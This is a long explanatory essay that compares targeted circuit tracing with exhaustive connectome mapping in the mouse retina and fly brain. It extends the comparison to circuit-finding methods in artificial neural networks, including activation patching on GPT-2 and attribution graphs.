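After their 2011 study, Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk joined a larger team to exhaustively map a patch of a second mouse retina, 114 by 80 micrometres. *Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina* (Helmstaedter, Briggman and colleagues, 2013) reports the reconstruction of 950 neurons in that patch. The inner plexiform layer is where bipolar cells, ganglion cells and amacrine cells (the class of interneurons that includes starburst cells) connect.

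Labelling the whole volume by hand would have cost about US$10 million. Instead, more than 224 students traced skeletons, and software filled in the shape of each cell around them. To catch mistakes, an average of six students independently traced each ganglion cell, and four traced each bipolar or amacrine cell. The work took more than 20,000 hours for 950 neurons, or about 21 hours each. At that rate, the 30 starburst and ganglion cells in the 2011 study would take about 630 hours, roughly 3% of the total. The real figure would be higher, because about half of the 950 neurons were bipolar cells, which are much smaller.

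The exhaustive 2013 map filled a gap in the earlier study by Briggman and colleagues, who had traced back only from wraparound contacts and could have missed another type of amacrine cell with less distinctive synapses. On–Off direction-selective ganglion cells shared 9.2% of their contact area with Off starburst cells and 11.4% with On starburst cells. No other medium-field or wide-field amacrine type (those whose branches spread at least moderately far) accounted for more than 2.5%, so a second major partner among these types is unlikely.

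The 2013 map contained about thirty times as many neurons as the 2011 reconstruction, but it could not have shown that most starburst synapses come from the null side. Nobody had recorded this retina's responses to light, so the preferred directions of its ganglion cells were unknown. The dendrites of every ganglion cell also extended beyond the imaged block.

The stain also hid the synapses, so Helmstaedter and colleagues measured the contact areas between cells. They used images of the conventionally stained retina from the 2011 study to estimate how often contacts of different sizes were synapses. They estimated a 50% chance of at least one synapse between a bipolar cell and a ganglion cell with a total contact area of 0.08 square micrometres, and a 95% chance at 1 square micrometre.

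### What thirty cells would cost today

Better software has since greatly reduced the work of tracing. *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) describes a map of nearly a square millimetre of mouse retina that should contain about 100,000 neurons. In the earlier project, Eyewire I, thousands of volunteers took about a year to proofread 400 ganglion cells from the 2011 images, with roughly 9,250 corrections and other actions per cell. The average ganglion cell in Eyewire II needed 55 such actions.

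Over 12 months, 28 researchers, 72 paid specialists and 11 volunteers proofread more than 25,000 Eyewire II cells, a quarter of the total. Ströh and colleagues estimate that this was 35% of the work, because the team concentrated on ganglion cells, which need the most corrections. They had finished about 90% of the ganglion cells, 29% of the amacrine cells and 16% of the bipolar cells.

Their median times give a rough idea of what it would cost to proofread the cells in the 2011 study today. Helmstaedter and colleagues class starburst cells as medium-field amacrine cells, so the estimate uses the median for that group:

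| Cells | Number | Median time per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganglion cells | 6 | 39 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Starburst cells | 24 | 34 minutes | 13.6 hours |
| All | 30 | | 17.5 hours |

The same medians give an estimate for the whole map, which should contain about 50,000 bipolar cells at 2 minutes each, 45,000 amacrine cells at mostly 19 to 34 minutes each, and 4,400 ganglion cells at 39 minutes each. The total is about 19,000 to 30,000 hours, similar to the time the students spent on the 2013 map, but for about a hundred times as many neurons. The thirty cells would take less than a thousandth of the total hours.

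The 17.5 hours cover only proofreading, not imaging or automatic segmentation. The Eyewire II team cut about 4,000 sections and has so far imaged 2,064 of them. A laboratory that had to produce its own images would save much less by tracing only thirty cells.

Medians also underestimate the total time, because a few difficult cells take far longer than the rest. Ganglion cells needed a mean of 55 edits but a median of 41. If time rises in proportion to edits, the average ganglion cell takes about 52 minutes, and six take 5.2 hours instead of 3.9.

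Proofreading also doesn't identify the synapses. Inspecting the 9,260 close approaches in the 2011 study at 30 seconds each would take 77 hours, more than four times as long as proofreading the cells. The Eyewire II team has automatically detected about 6.5 million ribbon synapses, the kind bipolar cells use, but is still working on detecting conventional synapses, which include those of starburst cells.

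The estimate also leaves out the recordings that identified each ganglion cell's preferred direction and the decades of experiments that led researchers to examine starburst cells. The 2011 result depended on both, and cheaper tracing does not reduce their cost.

### From half a fly brain to a whole nervous system

The makers of the fly maps do not give comparable figures for hours per cell, but the maps have grown quickly:

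| Map | Neurons | Synapses or connections |
|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (2020), part of a female's central brain | 25,000 | 20 million |
| FlyWire (2024), a female's whole brain | 139,255 | over 50 million |
| Male nervous system (2026), brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 125 million |

The male map has only about 20% more neurons than FlyWire but more than twice as many connections, so the two projects probably detected or counted synapses differently.

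Work on the whole-brain map began in 2019, according to FlyWire, and the main paper was published in October 2024. For the male map, researchers cut the nervous system into 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick, and imaged them on seven customised microscopes for about a year (*Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*). Checking took longer than imaging. Januszewski and Jain (2026) write in *A connectomics milestone* that even with automatic reconstruction, people still need years to verify and label the neurons in a fly brain. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) describe the male map as fully proofread in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*.

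The hemibrain is the closest comparison to the targeted tracing of the fly compass. It includes about 3,000 central-complex neurons, whereas Turner-Evans and colleagues had traced only selected cell types and had not identified most of those cells' output partners.

One of these gaps, the absence of EL neurons, turned out to be important. The targeted reconstruction left them out because nobody had yet proposed that the compass needed them. Plitt and colleagues found them in the hemibrain while looking for the compass's source of octopamine.

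An exhaustive map can be useful without being perfect. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* compared the wiring in the more thoroughly proofread parts of the central complex before and after the extra proofreading. The ratios between connections from one neuron type to another barely changed.

For example, suppose a neuron type has 100 known synapses onto one partner and 50 onto another. If further proofreading adds 20% to both, the counts become 120 and 60, and the ratio is still two to one. The ratio would change if the missing synapses were mostly on one partner, perhaps because its branches were thinner and harder to follow. The comparison suggests that this kind of bias was small in the central complex.

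The result is less reassuring for questions about whether a rare connection exists or how one neuron differs from others of its type. The hemibrain also includes the core of the central complex but leaves out most of several connected regions on the left side, so some neurons are cut off at the edge of the imaged tissue and proofreading can't complete them.

### Findings that nobody had asked for

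The strongest argument for exhaustive mapping is that it can find cells and connections that no hypothesis would have led anyone to trace. In the retina, Helmstaedter and colleagues found seven bipolar cells that matched none of the ten known types. They called these cells XBCs. The cells' axons spread widely but stayed within an unusually thin layer. Large genetic surveys had missed the type.

They also split a known type, BC5, by its connections. There were too many BC5 cells for a single type, so they sorted the cells by which of two kinds of ganglion cell each contacted more. The 22 cells that favoured one kind covered the retina with little overlap, as a true type should. The remaining 37 overlapped heavily and were probably a mixture. Greene and colleagues later applied the same kind of test to the BC5 cells in the 2011 retina. The test works only if every cell in the patch has been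 traced, because a missing cell leaves a hole that looks like a natural gap.

A third finding was a kind of ganglion cell, with no known counterpart in mice, that had extensive contact with both On and Off starburst cells. Helmstaedter and colleagues predicted that it responds to motion, and perhaps to its direction. Most of its dendrites lie between the two starburst layers, so researchers who searched only within those layers could have missed it, much as they overlooked the starburst input to J-type cells.

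Eyewire II has already revealed more oddities, including cells that seem to combine features of amacrine and bipolar cells. A17, a well-known amacrine type, separated into two groups that differ mainly in branch size, but it is not yet clear whether these are distinct types.

The map of the fly's central complex produced findings that tracing the compass alone would have missed. The central-complex team found more neuron types that may promote sleep than earlier studies had reported, and many of them had two-way connections with dopamine neurons that keep the fly awake. The team also traced new routes from the central complex to regions involved in feeding and egg-laying, so the central complex's influence probably extends well beyond navigation.

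Researchers mapping the male fly's right optic lobe, the main visual region on that side of the brain, sorted about 53,000 neurons into 732 types, about half of them newly named. Comparing whole maps also raises questions that researchers cannot answer by studying a single small circuit. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that behaviours specific to one sex depend on a small portion of the neurons. Researchers also had to compare the rest of the nervous system to learn how small that portion is.

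Researchers at Janelia, which led the male map, contrast it with decades of identifying and testing circuits one by one. Because the map includes both the brain and the nerve cord, they can follow a pathway from the eyes to the legs. The map can show which neurons might carry a signal along that pathway, but researchers still need recordings to find out which ones do so during a given behaviour.

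Some of these results are more secure than others. A new cell type is already a finding, and researchers can confirm it by checking for tiling or looking in a second animal. A proposed role in sleep or motion vision is still a hypothesis that needs testing, so counting both as discoveries overstates what an exhaustive map has produced.

### One set of images, many questions

The two approaches overlap, because both targeted studies depended on images that contained far more than their questions required. Kim and colleagues could reuse the 2011 images because Briggman and colleagues had imaged everything in their block, including the bipolar cells they ignored. Turner-Evans and colleagues traced their compass neurons in the whole-brain images later used to build FlyWire.

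The original question can still limit what others do with the images. The stain in the 2011 retina suited starburst cells, whose output synapses can be recognised by their outer shape, but it didn't suit bipolar cells. Ding and colleagues therefore needed a new retina to count bipolar synapses. The Eyewire II team used a stain that shows synapses, but its images still don't show gap junctions.

Exhaustive maps depend on targeted work. The central-complex team could interpret the wiring it mapped because earlier researchers had recorded from many of the same cell types. The optic-lobe team began by naming cells that anatomists already recognised, and used genetically labelled flies to settle dozens of difficult cases. The Eyewire II team used starburst dendrites, which lie at known depths, as landmarks to help correct for the curve of the tissue.

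Suppose the images and segmentation cost *F*, proofreading the cells for one question costs *q*, and proofreading everything costs *M*. Answering *n* separate questions then costs *F* + *nq*, while a full map costs *F* + *M*. Both totals include *F*, so the full map is cheaper when *n* is greater than *M*/*q*.

With *q* at 17.5 hours and *M* at 19,000 to 30,000 hours, that point comes at about 1,100 to 1,700 questions. The number would be higher if many questions involved some of the same cells, and lower if questions concerned larger circuits. Targeted tracing clearly takes fewer hours for a laboratory with one question. The choice is closer for a community of laboratories, such as the more than 30 that already contribute to Eyewire II.

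The formula assumes that both methods can answer the same questions. But finding unknown partners or testing whether a cell type tiles the retina requires tracing every cell in the area, even if tracing a few takes little work. A project can also stop partway. The Eyewire II team had proofread every cell in the central part of the ganglion cell layer but had not yet proofread most bipolar cells.

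### Complete maps of a worm and a chip

Critics of exhaustive mapping often point to *C. elegans*. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, and in 2021 others finished eight more after two years of work, a rate that Jain and Lichtman put at forty times the original. Yet nobody has fully explained how the worm's nervous system generates its behaviour. Size is not the main obstacle, since Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, put the connectomes of worms and sea squirts at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, compared with about 100 million for the fly.

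The worm map did have a question behind it, though. According to Jain and Lichtman, it was part of a plan to relate genes, the nervous system and behaviour. That goal was too broad for any particular pattern of wiring to confirm or refute. They blame the difficulty on evolution, which accumulates accidents and awkward fixes that are hard to explain simply. The map also lacked most of what determines how a synapse behaves, so we can't tell from the worm alone whether the difficulty came from missing data or the lack of a specific hypothesis.

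These possibilities are easier to tell apart in a computer chip, because nothing is missing from our knowledge of it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect. A simulation built from this wiring could run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

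An algorithm that grouped the chip's transistors by their connections found several types, some of which matched real functions such as storing a state. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how it processes instructions.

Jonas and Kording then removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 performed simple operations that some games needed and others did not, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Recordings were just as misleading, because some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn although they had no direct role in setting it.

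The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected that a brain and a microprocessor are completely different kinds of computer, so it is no surprise that they need different methods. He said in Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment* that a logic analyser, a standard tool for reverse-engineering chips, would fail on a brain.

This is a fair objection to treating the chip as a model of the brain. Neurons come in hundreds of types, so their wiring diagram contains more clues than one of identical transistors. But Jonas and Kording acknowledged many such differences and argued that most of them should make the chip easier to understand, since it is smaller, behaves predictably, and can be simulated to run any experiment. Their result shows that complete data and plausible-looking results are not enough to establish that a method works, though it does not prove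 that the methods fail on brains.

Jonas and Kording were also less critical of connectomics than their study's reputation suggests. They wrote that the wiring diagram was the crucial first step towards an accurate simulation. They thought lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also suggested that researchers who understood binary code and could control the inputs and outputs of one part of the chip might find a specific circuit, such as an adder.

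A one-bit adder shows why that would help. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives a sum and a carry. The sum is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the carry is 1 only when both are. A researcher who suspects that a group of transistors is an adder can try all four input combinations, then cut the carry output and try them again. Only the result for two 1s should change. In a running game, the same cut could cause a crash, which would reveal almost nothing about addition.

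The retina and compass studies resemble this hypothetical search more than the tests Jonas and Kording ran. In those studies, the researchers knew roughly what the circuit computed and could control its input, and rival mechanisms predicted different wiring. But the search also requires the right idea in advance. Jonas and Kording warned that if the brain is not simple, guessing and testing models may never lead to the correct one.

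The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. Jain and Lichtman propose judging it by whether researchers can simulate a circuit's activity and predict the effects of damage. The chip simulation already meets both standards, yet Jonas and Kording wanted an explanation in terms of parts such as registers and adders. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) also requires an account of how the network computes its function, beyond matching inputs and outputs. It defines success through minimal interventions, which rules out replacing the whole system with another that behaves the same way. An exhaustive map contributes directly to a simulation, but to explain the circuit in this second sense, someone must also work out what the parts are for.

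### Ten years of testing the fly's motion detectors

That step can take a long time, as it did for T4 and T5 neurons, the direction-selective cells of the fly's visual system. Researchers had studied the fly's responses to motion for years before others reconstructed a small piece of its visual system in detail and found that T4 and T5 cells receive different types of input at different positions along their dendrites. According to *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, this wiring suggested several testable proposals for how the cells detect direction, which led to a decade of experiments.

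A simplified cell with two inputs shows why the wiring alone did not establish how the cell detects direction. Suppose input A responds to one point in the fly's view, input B responds to the point beside it, and the two connect at different places on the dendrite. If both are excitatory and A's signal is slower, the signals arrive together when something moves from A's point to B's, so the cell prefers that direction. If B's signal is slower, the cell prefers the opposite direction. If B is inhibitory and its effect lasts, it suppresses the response to motion from B's point to A's, as in the veto that Barlow and Levick proposed for the rabbit. The synapses are in the same positions in all three cases, so only experiments can determine whether each input is excitatory or inhibitory and how much its signal is delayed.

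In the retina, recordings had already suggested that inhibition came from the null side, and tracing showed how. The order was nearly reversed in the fly, where tracing showed researchers which cells to record from and what to look for. The reconstruction was useful because researchers already knew that the cells detected motion and had tools to test the proposals. It covered only a small piece of the visual system, so its success can't be credited to whole-brain mapping.

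### The studies that nobody hears about

The retina and the fly compass make targeted tracing look efficient partly because they are famous successes. Scientists are less likely to publish a project if they traced the wrong cells or if the wiring fitted every hypothesis equally well. Ströh and colleagues list several retinal circuits that researchers worked out one at a time, including the night-vision pathway, but no failed attempts. The success rate of targeted studies is therefore unknown.

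The successful studies included some near misses. Turner-Evans and colleagues might have traced the wrong ring neurons if they had not first recorded from ring neurons. They also found no sign of the direct connection from PEG to compass neurons that modelers had assumed. That result was worth publishing because the same study found most of the other connections the theory required. On its own, it might have attracted much less attention.

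Failures would raise the average amount of work per answer. If only one targeted study in ten succeeds, the proofreading time per success rises from 17.5 hours to 175, which is still no more than about 1% of the estimate for all of Eyewire II. So even many undiscovered failures would not erase the time saved on tracing, but they would matter much more for the recordings and genetic experiments, which can take years for each attempt.

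The case for exhaustive maps also relies on selected successes, since people cite the cells and pathways that led to useful findings. But the makers of these maps publish the whole map whether or not it explains any behaviour, so it is easier to see how much remains unexplained. A fair comparison would need a list of questions written before either kind of study began, and a record of how many each kind answered and how much the follow-up experiments cost.

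## Tracing one circuit at a time in artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit adds its weighted inputs and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, so nobody designs the resulting mechanism. Researchers can record every unit, change any of them and run the same input again, which no biologist can do with a living retina.

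A targeted study of an artificial neural network starts with one behaviour and, ideally, rival mechanisms that could produce it. Researchers find the components that affect the behaviour, then change them in ways that would have different results under each rival mechanism. Finally, they check whether the proposed circuit (a set of components and their connections) can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network.

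*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an intervention may show only that a component matters, not what it does. If removing one unit ruins a network's addition, for example, the unit might hold one of the two numbers, add them, or just signal that the input is an addition problem. To distinguish these possibilities, Hu and colleagues recommend stating a hypothesis about what the component does, then predicting what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same.

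### A network trained to track its heading

In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019), Cueva, Wang and colleagues trained a network to track its heading, as the fly's compass does. The network had 100 units, any unit could connect to any other, and the weights started out random. At the start of each run, the network received its initial heading. After that it received only its turning speed, every 25 simulated milliseconds, and had to continually output its current heading.

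After training, 12 units were silent, and the team sorted the other 88 by what they responded to. Compass units responded to heading but hardly at all to turning speed. Shifter units responded to both, with some more active during clockwise turns and others during counterclockwise turns. The network had shown no clear tuning of this kind before training, so random connections alone could not explain the tuning.

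The connections between these units also resembled those of a ring attractor. Compass units with similar preferred headings excited one another, and those with opposite preferred headings inhibited one another. Clockwise shifters excited compass units a little further clockwise, and counterclockwise shifters excited those a little further counterclockwise, much as PEN neurons do in the fly.

Cueva and colleagues called their comparison with real brains largely qualitative. They wrote before researchers traced the fly compass, so they relied on light microscopy and on experiments that stimulated or silenced neurons. According to that evidence, each PEN neuron connects to one offset position, while each shifter in the network excited a broad range of compass units. The shifters also inhibited compass units on the opposite side, which nobody had observed in the fly.

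The later tracing points to another difference. A unit in this network can directly excite some units and inhibit others, while in the fly, inhibition between headings has to pass through separate cells. The network therefore matches the fly better in how one heading affects another than in which cells produce the effect.

The team cut each group's outgoing connections to test what the group does. Without the compass units' output, the activity bump disappeared, and it formed again when the team restored the connections. Without the clockwise shifters' output, the bump drifted counterclockwise with no turning signal, which suggests that the two sets of shifters normally cancel each other out. The compass units still held a steady bump without output from either set of shifters. These functions are less separate in the fly, where PEN2 neurons also seem to help hold the bump.

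The interventions therefore confirmed the roles the team had inferred from tuning and wiring. But Cueva and colleagues already knew how the fly compass was thought to work and did not propose a rival mechanism. They also had no measure of how closely a network that solved the task differently would have resembled the fly. Changing the training gave a more open result. Networks trained on slow turns developed more compass units, and those trained on fast turns developed more shifters, so animals that turn at different speeds might differ in the same way.

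### Activation patching

Language models are much larger, and researchers usually don't know beforehand which components matter. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at each token separately.

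Activation patching replaces the activity of a component on one input with its activity on another. As a small example, take a model with three attention heads whose outputs add up to its preference for "Mary" over "John". The correct answer is Mary for the first sentence and John for the second:

| Run | Head A | Head B | Head C | Preference for Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
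| Second sentence | −3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| First sentence, A from second | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| First sentence, B from second | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| First sentence, C from second | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Patching head A reverses the answer, so head A carries most of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. Patching head C changes nothing, although deleting it would lower the preference for Mary from 5 to 4. Head C raises that preference by the same amount whatever the sentence, so it can't help the model choose between the names. A patch can only reveal information that differs between the two inputs, so the choice of second sentence matters.

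### How GPT-2 picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be Mary, the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference in score was 3.56.

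They started at the output and worked backwards, much as Briggman and colleagues had traced inputs back from ganglion cells. At each step they patched only the route from one head to the next part of the circuit, using activity from sentences with three unrelated names. Near the output they found "name mover" heads, which attend to Mary and copy the name. Earlier heads stop the name movers from attending to John, and even earlier heads detect that John appears twice. Together, the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

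The team guessed each head's role from what it attended to and then tested the guess, rather than starting with rival circuits. For example, if name movers copy names, they should also do so outside these sentences. When the researchers gave them single names, each of the three name movers ranked the name it was given among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

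In one case they did compare two explanations. The heads that suppress John might pass on the name itself or the position where it first appears. The team built inputs in which these two signals disagreed and found that both had an effect, but position mattered more.

### Faithful but incomplete

A model circuit is faithful if it performs as well as the whole model when researchers switch off everything else. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their circuit with its average over the sentences with unrelated names. The 26 heads in the circuit then gave a score difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This test left all the MLPs running, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

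A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose that a model has two separate routes to the right answer and that either is enough. A circuit with only one route is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works. A complete circuit would respond like the full model whichever of its parts they removed:

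incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

*F* is the average score difference, *C* is the circuit, *M* is the full model and *K* is the group of components the researchers remove. This number should be small for every *K*.

GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. As with acetylcholine in the retina, a component could be important even though removing it had little effect.

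Even with the backup heads, the circuit was incomplete. It matched the model when the team removed random groups of heads or one class at a time from both. But when they searched for the groups whose removal would make the two differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one but failed even the easier completeness tests, so measuring faithfulness alone could not have revealed the incompleteness.

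If the model finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, as proposed, it should also make more mistakes when both names appear twice. An extra sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. This supports the account, though the model still chose correctly about three-quarters of the time with the extra sentence about Mary. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

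### Later tests of the name circuit

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the simpler one but not with random ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares six known circuits, including theirs, with random alternatives. Some tests used 100 random circuits, and others used up to 10,000 random connections. The two synthetic circuits met the ideal criteria, while the four found by hand met them to varying degrees.

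The 87% figure also depends on how the team measured it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by switching off whole heads. The heads inside the circuit therefore kept all their connections to one another, including any the circuit diagram left out.

A higher standard of faithfulness can require a far larger circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports how many connections were needed to reproduce performance on the same task in a model with 144 heads and 32,491 connections. Recovering 70% of the performance took 512 connections, 90% took 4,000 and 95% took 16,000, almost half the total. A short explanation of a behaviour may therefore account for most of the performance but leave out most of the connections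 needed for the rest. An adversarially trained version of the model needed only 2,000 connections to reach 95%, so the numbers also vary with training.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that the circuit for the name task also changes systematically with the sentence template.

Another useful baseline is the effect of removing an unrelated task's circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. The circuits shared most of their components, so the drop in accuracy did not show that a circuit was specific to its task. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific but varied much more within a task.

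A behaviour may not have a single correct circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested real models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Some circuits may score well only because they still work when artificial signals replace the rest of the network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that, of two circuits of the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness score can behave worse on new prompts. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found did very well on that behavioural measure, with 99% agreement. The later work has therefore weakened the claim that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism, but not the evidence that they can do the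 task.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are coarse units, and even a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore describe activity in terms of features, which are patterns that each represent something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at once.

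An attribution graph is a map of which features influenced one output on one prompt. The strength of each connection is the activity of the source feature multiplied by its weight onto the target, and the connections into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose that the prompt requests the capital of the state containing Dallas, and that three features contribute to a "say Austin" feature:

| Source feature | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
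|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Say a capital | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dallas | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The total is 3.9, and about half of it comes from Texas. If Dallas is also the main input to the Texas feature, the graph contains a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a weaker direct one. These numbers are invented, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of route for this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

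The researchers considered whether the model worked out the state and then its capital, or had just memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. To test the two-step explanation, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento. Memorisation alone would not predict this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

The model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding one for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected a feature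 for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems studied. The model may not always choose the rhyme before it starts the line, or the feature set may lack features for some of the planned words.

The graph for 36 + 59 had separate pathways for the approximate size of the answer and its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit would change but did not reliably predict its new value.

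Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. However, they labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

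### How closely the graphs match the model

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the original network, so Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the substitute matches the original. When they replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model with features, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because they had excluded prompts on which the model was very confident.

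For each prompt, they added a correction for whatever the features missed, so that the substitute gave exactly the same output as the model. Because the substitute could still reach that output through different mechanisms, they switched off features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graph also predicted effects on the output better than simple baselines such as how active a feature was. But when they made the same change to activity in the substitute and the original, the results diverged more with each layer.

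Researchers also have to simplify the graphs to read them. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features accounted for all the important inputs. Cutting it to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

The original method also took the model's attention as given, so it could show what information an attention head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, added an explanation of attention. Other researchers avoid the substitute network. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, for example, describes a way to trace the causes of attention from a single run of the original model.

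### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the network itself easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to follow.

They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as many components as it could without letting performance fall below a set level. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. The small circuits could do the tasks with all other components held at their average activity, and removing only the circuits severely impaired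 the full models.

The circuit for matching a closing quotation mark to the opening one has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another signals whether it is single or double. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model outputs a matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far to estimate how deeply the list is nested, then compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0 and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. A stray open bracket in a comment before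 a simple list can cause the opposite mistake.

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the full model made them. These predictions are stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because they were about inputs the team had not used to find the circuit. Dense models with similar abilities also failed on long lists.

However, the team worked out this mechanism after finding the circuit, not by choosing between rival explanations stated beforehand. They interpreted circuits by hand for only three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They were less sure about the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set.

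Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable systems. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a way to translate activity between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models have an understandable role on their own, which is not true of dense models.

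### Tests with better controls

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a targeted study of how a language model makes a verb agree with its subject, includes one of the clearest controls in recent work of this kind. In a sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets", for example, the verb has to match "key", even though "cabinets" is closer to it. The proposed circuit is a set of neurons in certain MLPs.

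If this set is complete, the other neurons in the same MLPs should not affect agreement. The researchers tested this by leaving the circuit alone and patching all those other neurons at once with activity from donor sentences. They used 192 sentences, each with 20 randomly chosen donors. Some donors had subjects that matched the original's in number (singular or plural), which showed how much the patching itself disturbed the model. Others had subjects of the opposite number, so patching would also bring in the wrong number if these neurons carried that information.

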